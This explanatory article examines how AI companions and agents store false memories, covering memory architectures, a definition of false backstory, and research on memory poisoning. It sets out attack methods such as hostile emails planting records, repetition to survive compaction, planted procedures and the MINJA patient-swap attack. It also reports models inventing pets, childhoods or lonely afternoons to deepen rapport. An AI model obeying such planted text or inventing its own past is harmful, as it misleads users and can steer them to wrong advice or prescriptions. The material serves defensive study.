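# False memories in AI companions: how invented facts persist, and what a companion should be allowed to remember

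## How an AI companion remembers from one conversation to the next

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, a partner or someone to confide in. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, describe two ways people get one. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI sell chatbots made for the role, and some users set up their own by giving a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude a persona and notes about their shared past. The notes matter a good deal to the relationship. One woman Feng and her colleagues interviewed felt hurt when her companion failed to remember her, even though she had built the system and recognised the lapse as an engineering problem.

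The language model inside a companion does not itself remember earlier conversations. Its weights, the numbers that make up the model, hold information from training, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. Anything more recent has to be given to the model as text. In Anthropic's developer interface for its Claude models, each request is independent by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation so far every time, and the model processes all of it again before replying. When a companion mentions something from last month, a program saved some text then and has now added it to the model's input.

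A session is one conversation, which *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) defines as a stretch of dialogue without long breaks. When a session ends, all that remains of it is what a program saved outside the model. During the session, the model works from its context window, the text it can read at once when it writes a reply. The window holds the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, plus material such as the persona, the developer's instructions and any saved notes. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the limit for its newest models as a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Leaving out old conversations can help even when they would fit, because accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context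 rot.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter summary. In the sequence Anthropic describes, the application holds back a message that might overflow the window and prompts the model to summarize the conversation so far. It then replaces the conversation with the summary and sends the model the waiting message. The summary can leave out details, and from then on the model has only the summary to work from.

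Compaction keeps a single session going. To carry anything into another session, a system needs persistent memory, which consists of records saved outside the model and read back later. Adding or changing a record is called a memory write, and choosing records and placing them in the context window is called retrieval. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note. On Thursday, that note appears in a new conversation before the user's first message.

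### The store, the writer, the retriever and the generator

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, reduce systems of this sort to four parts. M is the store of records. W is the writer, which adds records to it. R is the retriever, which picks some of them out, and G is the generator, the language model that replies. Let U stand for what the user sends in a session, including any web page or document that comes along with the message. Then the store after the session is

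M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

The writer takes in the session and the existing store and returns a set of new records, which may be empty. In a later session the user sends something new, U′, and the reply y is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U does not appear in the second line. The generator receives only the new message and whatever the retriever selected, so it can check a record against the old transcript only if the system kept that transcript and the retriever fetches it.

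Suppose Ana talks to her companion most evenings. One Tuesday she complains that her sister has cancelled a visit for the second time, and says she is too cross to ring her that night. By the next morning, the companion's store has a new record: "Ana has fallen out with her sister." The sisters talk that morning and all is well, but Ana never mentions this to the companion. In the notation, U is Tuesday's conversation, W(U, M) is the new record, and M′ is the store with that record added. The equations work the same way even though the record is false.

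The union sign in the notation is a simplification because it only adds records, while real systems also amend and delete them. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, Claude keeps notes as files that it can create, edit, rename or remove. So a false record need not be permanent, but something has to prompt the correction.

Systems also differ in which program writes the memories. In ChatGPT, the model talking to the user can call a memory tool mid-conversation. Mem0, a widely cited memory system, uses a separate manager that monitors the exchange and selects what to keep. This difference matters for stopping bad writes because, as Pulipaka and colleagues point out, a separate manager runs asynchronously from the conversation. By the time it runs, the system has already taken in whatever the user showed it.

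A system can also store records that never reach the model. One of the twelve open-source systems that Feng and colleagues inspected, dylan-heartbeat, is a companion add-on that keeps a diary of the times it sent the user no message. They found no code that feeds the diary back to the model, so the entries are stored but don't affect later conversations.

### Four channels for a memory write

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four write channels through which a sentence like the one about Ana's sister can enter memory, according to what triggers the write and what determines its content. The paper covers agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, but companions are increasingly built the same way.

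In the simplest case, a user explicitly asks the companion to remember something, and the system stores it without further reasoning. ChatGPT's memory began more or less this way. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that the 2024 version relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. If Ana had angrily told her companion to remember that she and her sister were finished, it would have stored that false record in her own words.

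She said nothing of the kind. She encountered a general policy of saving whatever seems important. Under this policy, the developer's instructions tell the model to look for material worth keeping, and anything that comes up in conversation can prompt it to save a memory. *M2A* (2026), a design for a personalised assistant, has the model check after each reply whether the conversation contained "information worth remembering", such as plans, preferences, relationships and milestones. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a consumer version, in which Claude saves individual topics as the user chats and the user can still say "remember this" to save something directly. Instructions can strongly encourage saving. The one that Anthropic attaches to its developer memory tool tells Claude to record its progress and thoughts as it goes, on the assumption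 that the context window might vanish at any moment.

Dash and colleagues regard such policies as a weakness, since words like "relevant" and "important" set no enforceable boundary. What gets stored then depends on how the model interprets the conversation. Developers can reduce this dependence somewhat. Feng and colleagues contrast GAIA, an assistant whose instructions accept the user's own statements as evidence and exclude the assistant's claims, with the companion Miru, which stores impressions the model forms from the dialogue. GAIA's rule would make Ana's false record less likely, though a model can still misread the user's statements.

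The third channel is compaction, where a summary of the conversation goes into persistent memory as well as the current session. The system writes the summary when the context window fills up or the session ends, and the wording depends on the summarisation prompt and how the model follows it. The summary could easily shorten "too cross to ring her tonight" to "not speaking to her sister".

A companion's summary can also be built from an earlier summary. The prompts in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalisation over repeated sessions, call for a list of facts about the user, as granular as possible, followed by a neutral account of the conversation. From the second session onwards, the model receives the previous summary and the latest transcript, with instructions to merge them. The prompt doesn't include earlier transcripts, so the model can't check the previous summary against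 the conversations it came from. A mistake in the first summary therefore passes into the second as if it were correct.

OpenAI's newer memory system works similarly to this channel, but it doesn't wait for a window to fill. A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming reviews many past chats and builds an up-to-date picture of the user. OpenAI introduced a first version in April 2025 to supplement the list of saved memories, and built the 2026 architecture on top of it. One aim is to keep records current, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip once July is over. The same process might correct Ana's record if she happened to mention a pleasant weekend with her sister, but it would have little evidence to use if she never brought the subject up.

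In the remaining channel, the system turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. Dash and colleagues write that this can be prompted by an unfamiliar workflow, recovery from an error, a correction by the user, or simply success. The model writes up what it did as a set of steps, which are retrieved for later tasks that look similar. (If the user asks for the write-up, it counts as an explicit request.) Companions run errands too; one of the women interviewed by Feng and colleagues has hers order takeaway, subject to her confirmation at the end. Suppose Ana's companion once helped her send out dinner invitations on a weekend when her sister was abroad. The saved procedure might include leaving the sister off the list. Dash and colleagues treat mistakes in procedures as more consequential than mistakes in facts, because a stored fact informs the model's reasoning while a stored procedure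 directly governs what it does.

### Three ways of reading back

By the following Tuesday, the context window that held the conversation is gone, but the record remains, and would remain even if Ana deleted the chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a saved memory made from it, and Anthropic likewise keeps Claude's memory entries when the source conversation is deleted. Ana now opens a new session. She wants to have her family and a few friends round for her birthday, and asks for help with the guest list.

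The retriever's next step depends on its design. The crudest method is to put every record in the context window. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this method to ChatGPT's saved memories, though OpenAI now describes a more selective system that looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response. If every record is included, the sentence about the sister is present whatever Ana asks about, whether the guest list or a soup recipe. This method cannot miss a record, but it requires more computation with every record added.

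Most research systems retrieve by similarity instead. A program converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the incoming message. It then compares them, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two lists taken as vectors:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Texts about related things score close to 1, and the retriever returns the K records with the highest scores. A message about a family birthday is likely to score well against a record about a sister, but a request for soup probably won't. In *MemUse* (2026), a study of an AI diary companion, one version of the system fetches the ten most similar memories and inserts each with its date, while another reads back the summary of the previous session. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* also applies the method within a session. Its system keeps only the most recent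 messages in the window, and when an older exchange matches the current message, it brings back that exchange and the ones on either side. Because the score measures what a record is about, a false record on the right topic scores as well as a true one.

The other option is to give a second model the message and the stored records, and have it return those it classifies as relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues used this arrangement for their main retrieval results because they thought it closer to what deployed assistants with capable models do. A second model can select relevant records that a similarity score might rank low. For example, if Ana wrote only that she had been feeling alone lately, it could well select the record of the quarrel. In some systems, the model that replies runs its own searches instead. *M2A* allows several in a row, each refined using the results of the last. In Claude's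 consumer app, searches of past chats show up in the conversation, so the user can at least see that a search took place.

Any of these methods could supply the record when Ana asks about the guest list. The generator receives her message along with the sentence about her sister. It suggests inviting her parents, a cousin and some friends, and adds that it might be easier to leave her sister out this year, which would be considerate advice if the record were true.

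Ana might not be able to tell where the suggestion came from. Feng and colleagues observe that a familiar-sounding reply does not reveal whether it rests on something the user said or something the system inferred. ChatGPT can list sources beneath a response, but OpenAI cautions that the list may leave out some of what shaped the response. The dates in *MemUse* would show the model when a record was made but not who supplied it. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking a record's provenance, meaning its recorded origin.

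### Prompt injection and memory injection

So far Ana's false record has come from a misreading, but someone could also have planted it. Language models receive everything in the context window as one sequence of tokens, with no structural division between instructions to follow and material only to read. Prompt injection exploits this by getting a model to obey text in material it reads, such as a web page or an email, as an instruction. For example, a user asks for a summary of a page, and a line that the user may never have seen induces the model to leak private information. In a system without persistent memory, the influence normally ends with the session, and an attacker has to get the model to read the text again to repeat it.

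In memory injection, hostile text causes the writer to save a false or harmful record in the store, and the attack takes effect when the retriever later returns that record. Many papers call this memory poisoning. Pulipaka and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot access the store, does not know what is in it, and is not present in any later conversation. The attacker controls only a document that the user brings to one session. Even so, the attack caused all six models they tested to save false records, at widely differing rates.

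Memory poisoning differs from ordinary prompt injection mainly in how often the attacker has to succeed. According to Dash and colleagues, an ordinary injection needs the hostile text to be in the context window every time, while a poisoned memory needs only one successful write. After that, the system's own retriever adds the hostile text to the context of every session where the record seems relevant.

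Suppose that on that first Tuesday an acquaintance with a grudge had emailed Ana, she had asked the companion to summarise the email, and text in it had made the companion save the same sentence about her sister. That sentence would still be in the store a week later. A filter that checks incoming messages for hostile text would correctly pass Ana's question about the guest list, because the email would no longer be in the conversation.

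## What makes a backstory false

Ana's companion can store the same false sentence about her sister by misreading something or by taking it from an acquaintance's email. A definition of false backstory has to cover both cases. It also has to exclude stories people tell their companions, records that were once true, and wrong answers a chatbot gives even though every stored record is right.

A backstory is what the system holds to be the past of the user, the companion or their relationship, including facts that carry on into the present, such as an age or a job. A record of this kind is a false backstory when:

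1. the claim it makes was untrue when the system stored it, and
2. the system uses the claim as true, meaning that the claim shapes replies or actions outside any fiction, and the system does not treat it as a guess or as somebody's unconfirmed word.

The words "when the system stored it" exclude facts that have since gone out of date. If Ana left a bakery job in June, a record from March that she works there was true and needs an update. Feng and colleagues found that the companion pulse and the assistant GAIA both keep superseded facts alongside current ones, so the old job would stay on file as history. A record that was never true has no correct earlier version to restore. But an outdated fact can become a false backstory if the system stores it again as current. Suppose a background process summarizes the old conversations in September and writes that Ana works at a bakery. That sentence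 was untrue when the process wrote it, so it is a false backstory, even though its source was accurate.

In an ordinary recall error, the stored memories are correct and the mistake happens afterwards. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, tests for this by scoring memory extraction, updating and final answers separately. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced wrong answers about long conversations to the earliest stage that failed. Of the errors on questions that the conversation did answer, 63.8% began at retrieval. When the conversation contained no answer and the system gave one anyway, 97.7% of the errors began when the system wrote unsupported or overgeneralised content to the store. A false backstory would mostly appear in this second group, as a confident answer to a question the system should have declined. A recall error can also become a false backstory later,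 if the system saves its own mistaken reply as a fact.

Role-play does not meet the definition's other condition. Suppose Ana and her companion spend an evening pretending to be smugglers in 1790. The system can accurately record that they played smugglers, but not that Ana has a criminal past. Storing the plot is harmless as long as the system uses it only to resume the game.

### Who wrote it, whom it concerns and whom it misleads

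Cases that meet the definition can be sorted by three questions. Authorship is the least straightforward, because one party can decide to save something while another supplies the content. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories that 80 people donated for research. ChatGPT initiated 96% of the entries without an explicit request to remember or forget something, but 84% of all entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. For tracing a falsehood, who supplied the content matters more than who decided to save it, so here a record's author is whoever supplied its claim: the user, an outsider whose text the system read, or the model.

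The subject of the record determines who could notice the mistake. Ana knows whether she has fallen out with her sister, but she has no such knowledge of what her companion was doing last Thursday. She can check claims about their earlier conversations only against her own memory.

A record can mislead the system, the user or both. It misleads the system only in the sense that the model generates replies from a false premise. A record can also harm someone it doesn't mislead, such as Ana's sister, who doesn't get invited.

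| Record | Whose claim | Whom it concerns | Whom it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's quarrel, from a misreading | the model's | the user | the system, and Ana if she trusts its advice |
| Ana's quarrel, from a hostile email | an outsider's | the user | the system, and Ana if she trusts its advice |
| A childhood that a user invents for her companion | the user's | the companion | nobody, while it remains a fiction |
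| A user's false age | the user's | the user | the system |
| A wrong guess about a user's mood | the model's | the user | the system, and perhaps the user |
| A user's silence, stored as coldness | the model's | the relationship | the system |
| An afternoon the companion "spent" alone | the model's | the companion | the user, if she believes it |

### Invented childhoods and false ages

An invented backstory becomes false when the system treats it as fact outside the fiction. Suppose a woman writes her companion a childhood in a fishing village, and the system answers questions about it as though it had happened. If she asks for dinner ideas and the reply mentions his grandmother's fish stew, the conversation is still within the fiction. If she asks whether a mole needs a doctor and the reply reassures her that his cousin from the village had one just like it, the system is using an invented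 person as evidence about her health. A summary could accidentally cause the same error by shortening "in our story, he grew up in a fishing village" to "he grew up in a fishing village".

A user can be moved by the fiction without being misled by it. Two of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed could tell the fiction from the facts. One said that she knew AI had no consciousness, but that her companion felt more like a conscious being as it became able to express more. The other valued her companion's independent personality while allowing that it might be simulated.

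When a model invents its own backstory, the user has not agreed to the fiction. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, uses the term self-confabulation for replies in which a model makes up a past for itself to deepen rapport, such as pets, a working-class childhood or a recent breakup. This happened on about 40% of turns when the user's messages invited the model to share something in return, and adding a single instruction stopped it. The test material was chosen to elicit the behaviour, so the 40% figure should not be read as an estimate for everyday conversation. Chen treats these inventions as a form of deception separate from false facts about the user.

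If a companion says it has a dog, that is only a false statement until a system saves it. N.E.K.O, one of the companions in the study by Feng and colleagues, has code that collects what the character says about itself as well as facts about the user. If the dog were saved this way, later sessions could treat it as fact, and the user would have no reason to think of it as a game.

Lies told by users create a different problem. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells his companion that he is nineteen, and the system stores "The user is 19". This record is a false backstory that misleads only the system, though it may well harm the boy. Most proposed checks would accept it. GAIA's rule would treat his word as evidence. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, requires most kinds of record to be "directly stated or explicitly confirmed", and he did state his age as nineteen. Liu and Zhao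 (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, ask whether the conversation history supports the full meaning of a record, and here it does. All three compare the record with the conversation, so they would accept a record that accurately repeats the user's lie.

The system could instead store "The user says he is 19", which is true whatever his age. That wording helps only if it changes how the companion treats him. If the companion still treats him as an adult without hesitation, it is using the claim as true. The definition therefore depends on how the system uses a claim as well as what the record literally states.

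### Guesses and empty afternoons in twelve open-source systems

Suppose Ana sends a few curt replies because she is on a train with a poor signal, and her companion stores "Ana has been feeling low", although nobody had told it this. If she happened to be feeling low, the record would be true and so not a false backstory, but the companion would have had no better grounds for storing it.

How readily systems store such guesses depends on their configuration, which Feng and colleagues examined in twelve repositories (public collections of a project's code): four companion systems, four assistants, one system meant for both purposes, and three components that add memory or timed activity to other systems. They read the code, prompts and documentation but did not run any of the code. They could therefore establish what these systems are set up to store, but not how often they store a wrong guess.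 They did not study commercial companions, whose code is not public.

GAIA's rule against counting the assistant's own claims as evidence is meant to keep guesses from being treated as facts. But the rule is a prompt instruction that no code enforces, so it works only to the extent that the model follows it. Miru does store the model's impressions, and its prompts tell the model to attend to the user's emotional triggers, habits and growing familiarity. Another companion, Psycheros, has a model select moments by their emotional tone and significance to the relationship.

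Miru could also plausibly create a false record of the relationship. Its prompt describes silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness, and the system includes the user's responses to its earlier messages in its account of how the relationship has developed. If a user were away for a week of exams, the system could record that they were growing distant. Feng and colleagues found no code that would show the user such a note.

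Companions and assistants do not differ consistently in what they remember. In one of its modes, the companion N.E.K.O skips stretches of conversation in which the user wrote nothing, and its summaries are meant to preserve the user's corrections. Sentient records facts about health and relationships, even though it is an assistant.

Two designs from October 2026 handle guesses in opposite ways. *DyadMem* excludes "assistant guesses, mood-matching or weak inference" from most long-term records. It also bars one-off emotions and complaints by default, so Ana's Thursday would leave no lasting trait. *PreCoMem* stores guesses but labels them. It marks each belief as a fact or a hypothesis and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. Supporting evidence raises a hypothesis's score, a lack of evidence lowers it, and once the score passes a threshold the system relabels the hypothesis as a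 fact. A fact that later evidence contradicts loses confidence, which makes retrieval less likely to pick it, but the system never relabels it as a hypothesis.

The label is useful because it lets the model reply "you seemed a bit down" instead of "since you've been depressed". But if the companion misreads short messages as sadness, it may do so again on the next train journey. Each misreading would count as support for the guess, and enough of them could push it over the threshold.

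A record can also contain a guess even when its parts are true. Liu and Zhao give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The conversations might establish the move and the job but not a connection between them. A summary can also record a plan as something the user did. Ha and colleagues describe a similar error, in which a single event becomes a general rule. A friend's headache improves after ibuprofen, and the system stores the claim that ibuprofen works for headaches, although it can trigger symptoms in people with asthma.

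Liu and Zhao took 400 records from two memory-writing systems and searched the earlier conversation for support beyond the passages each record cited. Between 17% and 21% still lacked support. When language models then decided which records to admit, they accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the method of checking. Unsupported records aren't necessarily false, since a guess can be right, and a well-supported record can be based on a lie. Still, the results suggest that a second model checking each write will miss most bad guesses.

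The hardest case is time that a companion says it spent alone. In pulse, a timer called a heartbeat runs the model when the user has sent nothing, and the prompt lets it choose to explore, create, contact the user or rest. Even if the model chooses rest, the program saves an episode with a short note and includes these episodes in the input to later heartbeats. The notes therefore influence later heartbeats, unlike the unread diary in dylan-heartbeat.

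Such a note can be true if it describes something that happened, such as "The three o'clock heartbeat ended in rest." But "I spent the afternoon watching the rain and missing you" is false, because the model ran briefly when the timer fired and did nothing in between. The code that Feng and colleagues read includes a plain factual note as a fallback, but otherwise leaves the wording to the model. Psycheros has an optional mode, off by default, that prompts for first-person notes on the "texture" of passing time, which comes much closer to requesting invented experiences like watching the rain.

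A companion can also do something real while its user is away. One interviewee had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website, and she was moved when she saw that it had done so. If the search happened as she described, a record of it would be true. She knew she had programmed the wake-up herself but still regarded the search as her companion's own decision.

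All ten interviewees were women aged 19 to 37, recruited through one social media platform. They had all built or modified their companions, and nine described them as romantic partners. People who had set up the timer themselves would at least know what actually happened during an afternoon the companion described, while someone using a finished app might have only the companion's account.

### A companion whose memory never accumulated

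A companion can give an inaccurate account of its memory even when its stored records are accurate. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) found this in Lita, a companion they built and deployed on the workplace chat service Slack. Nine of their colleagues used it for about 32 days in spring 2026. Afterwards the researchers compared the colleagues' ratings with the program's code and its complete log of memory writes.

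Lita had three layers of lasting memory: facts about each user, a user model that held observations about the user's patterns of behaviour, and a self-narrative in which Lita recorded what it had "noticed" about itself. Entries in the last two were supposed to strengthen with repetition. Each started with a confidence of 0.3, and when a later observation matched it, the program was supposed to add 0.1 rather than store a duplicate. After four matches, an entry would reach 0.7 and the system would treat it as settled.

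The program never matched any two entries. It split each entry into words at the spaces and required two entries to share at least three words. The entries were in Japanese, which is normally written without spaces, so the program treated each entry as one long word. Of the 1,225 possible pairs among the 50 self-narrative entries left at the end, none shared even one word by this test.

As well as causing duplicates, the problem affected which entries the program removed. When a store was full, the program was meant to remove the entry with the lowest confidence, but every entry still had a confidence of 0.3, so it removed the oldest instead. It discarded 73.6% of the 402 observations in the user model. The heaviest user lost the most, keeping 12 of 61 observations, while the lightest user kept 10 of 15. The layer of plain facts worked as designed and kept all 253 entries.

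None of this was obvious to the people using Lita. They rated its memory of past conversations at 66.7% of the scale, and that layer did work. But they also rated its understanding of their interests at 50%, although the store behind that ability had discarded almost three-quarters of its contents. They were more sceptical of Lita's claim that it was changing and growing through its conversations, and only one of the nine agreed with it.

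The ratings came from nine colleagues of the system's builders, so they cannot show how users in general judge a companion's memory. There was no comparison group, and seven of the nine had sessions of under five minutes. The questionnaire was anonymous, so nobody can check whether the people whose observations Lita discarded felt less understood. The code and logs establish the memory failure, which would be just as certain with one user. The ratings add a single clear instance in which two layers of memory failed for a month and users still had moderately good impressions of the companion's memory.

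Ikeda and Ishikawa also estimated what a working comparison would have done by replaying the 184 self-narrative entries with a language model as judge. When the model merged entries that added nothing new about Lita, it combined 47 of them, and two reached the settled level. The estimate is shaky because two people who judged a sample of the pairs agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance.

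### Checking a companion's account of itself

Lita suggests that a companion's account of itself is no evidence of what its store holds. The generator produces "talking with you has changed me" from its context window, which may not show which records the store has strengthened or discarded. The wording can come straight from a prompt. Of Lita's 184 self-narrative entries, 99.5% opened with one of two phrases that the developers had supplied as examples. Chen's examples also support this conclusion, because the models invented pets and childhoods with no stored record behind them.

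Users can test some of a companion's claims against its behaviour. Ikeda and Ishikawa divide these claims by where the evidence lies. Lita described itself as sensitive to sound, and the transcripts support this. Words about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages it initiated, against 3.5% of the users' messages. For a claim such as "I understand you", much of the evidence lies with the user. Claims about memory are harder to test because the evidence is inside the system, and the user sees only part of its output.

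If Ana's companion brings up her sister's name in a new session before she has mentioned it in that session, the name almost certainly came from a stored record. A correct and specific recollection is good evidence for that one record. It is poor evidence about everything else, because a successful recall is easy to notice, while hundreds of discarded observations leave nothing to notice. Lita's users could list what it currently remembered about them, but the list did not include what it had lost.

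Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that users who give credit for the successes they can see also give credit to the parts they cannot see. They acknowledge that they argued for this without measuring it. Their colleagues might have rated Lita low on closeness because they had spent so little time with it, or because people want a deeper relationship before they endorse statements about closeness.

Some false backstories are easier to check this way than others. If the companion asks Ana how things have been since the quarrel, she can tell it that there was no quarrel. If it only leaves her sister off a guest list, she sees an odd suggestion and has to work out the reason. If it tells her about a quiet afternoon it spent by the window, she has no memory of her own to compare that with and would need to check the heartbeat log.

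## How outside text becomes a stored memory

Once Ana asks her companion to summarise the acquaintance's email, a false claim in it can become a memory in four steps.

The program places the email in the context window with everything else the model will read. While working on the summary, the model treats a passage in the email as a fact about Ana. It then writes a record, either straight away with its memory tool or later, when it summarises the session for the store. The program saves the record in the model's wording. The record reads "Ana has fallen out with her sister" and doesn't show that the claim came from someone else's email.

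The same letter could fool a person handling Ana's post, but that person would probably remember who wrote it and might ask Ana about it. Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that make memory systems easier to fool. Some are in the models, some in the instructions developers write, and the rest in the surrounding software.

Models have no boundary between instructions and data, so a request in the email can work as though Ana had typed it. They also can't reliably identify where each statement came from when a context window mixes text from several places, so a stranger's claim about Ana's family may count for as much as her own account. Preventing a model from following commands in emails would not fix this second problem, because the model could still pick up a false statement from an email and later attribute it to Ana.

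When the rules for saving memories are vague, outside text can be stored without a command to save it. If the developer's instructions tell a companion to keep important facts about the user's relationships, news of a family quarrel qualifies. The acquaintance would only need to guess that companions save that sort of thing. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a similar scenario from the security firm Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that includes text too small for a person to notice. The text describes a company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the company.

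Compaction has a similar gap, because summary prompts seldom instruct the model to separate the user's statements from text from documents. An outsider can exploit this by repeating a claim, since the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. The outsider can also influence when compaction happens, because a long enough document fills the context window and triggers compaction while the claim is still in the window.

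Most systems then save whatever the model has decided to keep, without checking it first. For stored procedures, the consequences can grow over time. Hermes, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, revises its procedures as it uses them and treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed. If an outsider's step gets into a procedure, each successful run makes that step look more trustworthy, and later steps may come to depend on it.

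### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to test how often such attacks work. It has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones for measuring false alarms. Each attack case gives the agent a task and some outside material containing a hostile passage. After the session, a language model judge checks the agent's memory store and counts a successful write if any record expresses the attacker's intended instruction, even in different words. A second session then opens with a question on a related subject, and the judge decides whether the agent's answer or action reflects the planted record.

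The agents were OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and Hermes, from Nous Research. Both ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts and memory settings. The cases fall into six classes that together cover all four write channels. OpenClaw does not turn finished tasks into procedures, so the last class applies only to Hermes.

| Attack class | What the outside text does | OpenClaw: write rate | OpenClaw: influence rate | Hermes: write rate | Hermes: influence rate |
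|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | tells the agent to save something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before compaction | repeats a claim so that the summary keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | states a falsehood that fits the saving rules, with no command | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
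| False precedent | describes a past task that never took place, with a harmful step in it | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Planted procedure | gets a harmful step into a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Dash and colleagues call the second measure the retrieval success rate, but it measures influence on later behaviour. If a planted record had no effect, the figure does not show whether the agent failed to retrieve it or retrieved it and ignored it. The measure also covers only the cases in which the write succeeded. To get the chance that an attack works from start to finish, the two rates have to be multiplied:

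P(write and influence) = P(write) × P(influence | write)

For a plausible false fact on OpenClaw, that is 0.0833 × 0.0593, or about one attempt in 200. On Hermes it is 0.645 × 0.4212, or more than one in four. Averaging this product across all classes gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. On OpenClaw, a conditional command was almost four times as likely as an explicit one to produce a record, but those records had much less influence, so the two come to about 9% and 8%.

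The plausible false fact is the class closest to the sentence about Ana's sister, and the one where the agents differed most in how often they saved the planted text. Their saving rules help to explain the difference. A command can get a record saved under almost any policy if the model obeys it, but a false statement with no command is saved only if the agent would save a true statement of the same kind. Hermes has a permissive policy and saves often, while OpenClaw is more conservative. Hermes also compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, roughly a page of text, and hostile material can easily reach that limit.

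Reading memory more freely also adds to the risk. Hermes copies its persistent memory into the model's instructions at the start of each session, so a planted record is there whatever the user asks. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. Since the two agents ran the same model, the difference between them must come from the software and prompts around it. But the experiment did not change one setting at a time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

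Companions are probably more like Hermes. People want a companion to remember small things they mention in passing, so it needs generous rules for what to save. A companion that puts every record in the context window also reads its memory much as Hermes does.

The exact percentages are less likely to carry over to companions. The six models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested saved planted records at very different rates, and MPBench tested only one model. The MPBench attacks had goals such as stealing passwords, skipping security checks and promoting products, and none was designed to give the user a false family history. For email, web pages and Slack messages, the test put the hostile text directly in the context window, labeled it as outside data, and told the agent not to trust it. A companion that gave its model no such warning might do worse. The influence rates may overstate the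 effect in ordinary use, because the follow-up questions were chosen to match the planted record, and most of what a user says later would be about something else.

Detectors built for prompt injection also caught fewer of the attacks that contained no command. According to *MemLineage* (2026), another study, *Zombie Agents*, got web content into an agent's long-term memory using only the agent's ordinary memory updates, and the content later led the agent to take unauthorised actions.

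### MINJA and the question of a full memory

An outsider who can talk to the assistant can plant a memory without using a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called MINJA that works through ordinary questions. Some earlier attacks relied on writing to the memory store directly.

MINJA targets agents that learn from examples. Each record in the store holds an earlier question and the reasoning the agent used to answer it. When a new question arrives, the retriever finds the most similar earlier questions, and the model follows the reasoning stored with them. In the medical version, the attacker asks about one patient and adds a claim that this patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent works the claim into its reasoning, and the system stores the result. The attacker then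 asks more questions with less and less of the claim attached, because the stored examples increasingly supply the faulty reasoning. Eventually the store contains normal-looking questions with reasoning that swaps the two patients. A doctor who asks about the first patient may get the second patient's prescription.

Dong and colleagues counted an injection as successful when the attacker's question led the agent to produce the intended reasoning. This happened for 98.2% of the attacker's questions across agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions. Later questions about the victim got the intended wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time on average, ranging from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% for a shopping agent running GPT-4o. These figures can't be ranked against MPBench's. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) warns against comparing success rates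 across attacks that work differently, and MPBench also defines a successful write differently.

The memory stores in these experiments began almost empty. The medical agent had four harmless records and the others had none, although the researchers mixed 30 to 50 harmless questions in with the attacks. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) called such conditions idealised in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* and tested attacks on stores that already held genuine records.

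They repeated the attack on a medical agent, first with an empty store. It succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama 3.1 8B. When they put six genuine records in the store before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67% and 0%. The retriever returned only three records for each question, and with GPT-4o-mini these were usually the genuine ones. Llama's system still accepted nearly all the poisoned records, but the model followed the correct examples instead. When the retriever returned ten records, success rose to 38% and 27.27%.

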